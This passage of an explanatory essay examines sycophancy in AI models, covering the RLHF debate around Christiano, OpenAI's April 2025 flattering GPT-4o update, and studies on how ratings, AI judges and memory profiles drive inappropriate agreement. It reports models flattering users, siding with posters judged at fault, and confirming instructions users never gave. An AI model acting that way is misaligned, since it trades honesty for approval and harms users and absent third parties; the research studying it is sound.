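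By the end, Christiano and his critic were closer than they had seemed at first. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion as 2–5% of all AI investment, using the critic's broad definition. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and language models had brought it forward by a few days. These are all guesses, and the critic was more worried about the number of companies entering the race than about how many weeks sooner advanced AI would arrive.

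Another commenter argued that Christiano's work had achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and that he was responsible for the harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

The two-number example supports Christiano's answer, though it doesn't show that the benefits were larger. Suppose RLHF moved AI from p = 0.80 and w = 1 to p = 0.85 and w = 2.5. Having it a year early would be worth −0.25. If it had raised p to 0.95 instead, the early year would be worth 2.25. Companies would have developed RLHF anyway, which limits how long the effect lasts but doesn't determine whether it is good or bad. The example also leaves out the main benefit Christiano cites, which is that early work on RLHF might help researchers raise p later by other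 methods.

It may be too early to judge whether Christiano's early work was worthwhile, because that depends on what researchers build on it. For new research, the commercial incentive strengthens Hendrycks and Mazeika's case. Companies already pay people to make AI more likeable, and a safety researcher who joins them probably adds little. Some have suggested that safety researchers leave this work to product teams and focus on failures that RLHF won't fix, such as a model that learns to win approval instead of doing what people want. Christiano would agree with part of this. He warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment, and he favoured research on, among other things, questions whose answers people can't easily judge and cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

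### What customers reward

Suppose a client tells an assistant that they want to invest money from a joint savings account in a friend's restaurant. The assistant could try to please the client, serve the client's interests, or protect other people.

| Aim | What the assistant might do | Who can tell if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Please the client | Praise the plan | The client, immediately |
| Serve the client's interests | Point out that the client will need the money in March | The client, perhaps not until March |
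| Serve other people's interests | Ask whether the client's partner, who owns half the money, has agreed | The partner, who isn't the customer |

An assistant can usually please a client, serve the client's interests and avoid harming others at the same time. If a client asks what compound interest is, a correct explanation does all three. When these aims conflict, a rating at the end of the conversation mostly measures whether the assistant pleased the client.

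In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The updated model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreement.

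OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because users who tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but it still trained a sycophantic model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

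Demand also worked against flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, after reviewing early usage and user feedback. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, wrote that several journalists were already planning stories about the chatbot's personality, and quoted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People objected when the flattery was obvious, but a model that flattered them more subtly might have kept its high ratings.

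Later research suggests that subtler flattery is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Reddit users can be wrong about morals, but they are unlikely to have been wrong about half of these posts.

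Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one that didn't automatically take their side. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a related experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

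Pleasing the user can clearly harm someone else here. The friend or relative who didn't get an apology wasn't in the conversation and couldn't rate it. The experiment measured people's intentions, so we don't know how many apologies it prevented.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled AIs in random order: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. They tended to say that it was the easiest to talk to and had understood them best. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

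In another of their experiments, 1,364 people either talked to one of these AIs every other day for three weeks or were in a group that used none. Those who used the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who had used the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory.

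Customers can therefore feel understood by a system that retains nothing about them. The sycophantic AI gained appeal without learning more, much as Takayanagi and colleagues' financial adviser became more acceptable with an extroverted persona. In the two-number example, flattery could raise influence (w) while lowering p. If w rose from 1 to 1.5 and p fell from 0.80 to 0.78, the average loss would grow from 1 to 1.8, but the developer would see only that customers were happier.

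The problem is more complicated than a constant preference for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three collections of human judgements about AI answers. It uses a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

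| Collection | Who made the judgements | All claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users voting on an open website | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries, in a project on diverse values | 1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. People also had good reason to prefer agreement when the user was right. Chatbot Arena's 23.4 points is the worrying figure because it comes from the setting most like an ordinary product. Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly the other way on the same kind of claim, so developers can reduce the pressure to flatter by changing whom they ask and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these collections, so they can't say how much flattery each would produce.

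Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily reduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 such values, and on opposite criteria. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria favoured the value and 36.9% when they opposed it. The researchers had looked for values likely to have this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results. The experiment shows that a well-meant definition of helpfulness can introduce flattery, but not how often this happens.

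### Memory and personal profiles

Many assistants now keep notes about their users or look up old conversations, which gives them more opportunity to help and to flatter. OpenAI saw cases where ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect in 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented user when it shouldn't, and sent them with and without a paragraph describing that user. When the description came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. Describing a different user had little effect, so the models seemed to respond to the content of the description, not just its presence.

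The effect was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, so a profile need not make a model much more sycophantic. The effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The users were invented and the messages were meant to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often real assistants flatter people.

The models also agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any profile, they agreed inappropriately with such users 34% of the time on average, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to disagreement. If the models were detecting a real preference for agreement, satisfying it was bad for the users who most needed someone to disagree with them.

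How an assistant stores its memories may matter as much as what it remembers. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that read the whole chat history with models that used one of three memory systems that extract facts from it. The memory systems made models more sycophantic, and the extraction step was an important cause. Sycophancy fell when the system also kept the assistant's side of the conversation or summarised the history. One possible explanation is that a short note can preserve a user's mistake without the correction. For example, a client might say that a fund can't lose money and be corrected by the assistant. If the system records only that the client considers the fund safe, the assistant may later assume that the fund is safe.

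Memory also lets an assistant flatter users in a new way, by agreeing that they told it something when they never did. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes this in its tests. A client who wrongly believes they gave an instruction last month would be pleased to hear the assistant confirm it, but the mistake could be expensive.

Personal information about a user can make an AI more or less deferential, depending on its role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalisation generally made the models more emotionally supportive. It also made them more willing to challenge the user's assumptions when their role was to give advice, but they gave up their positions more often under pressure when they acted as a social equal. Similarly, in Gorman and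 Armstrong's recommender simulation, the same knowledge of users helped or harmed them depending on the system's objective.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a task calls for correcting the user. This could reduce flattery, but the profile may contain information the assistant needs to give good advice. Without the profile, the assistant might judge the restaurant investment more objectively but not know that the client needs the money in March.
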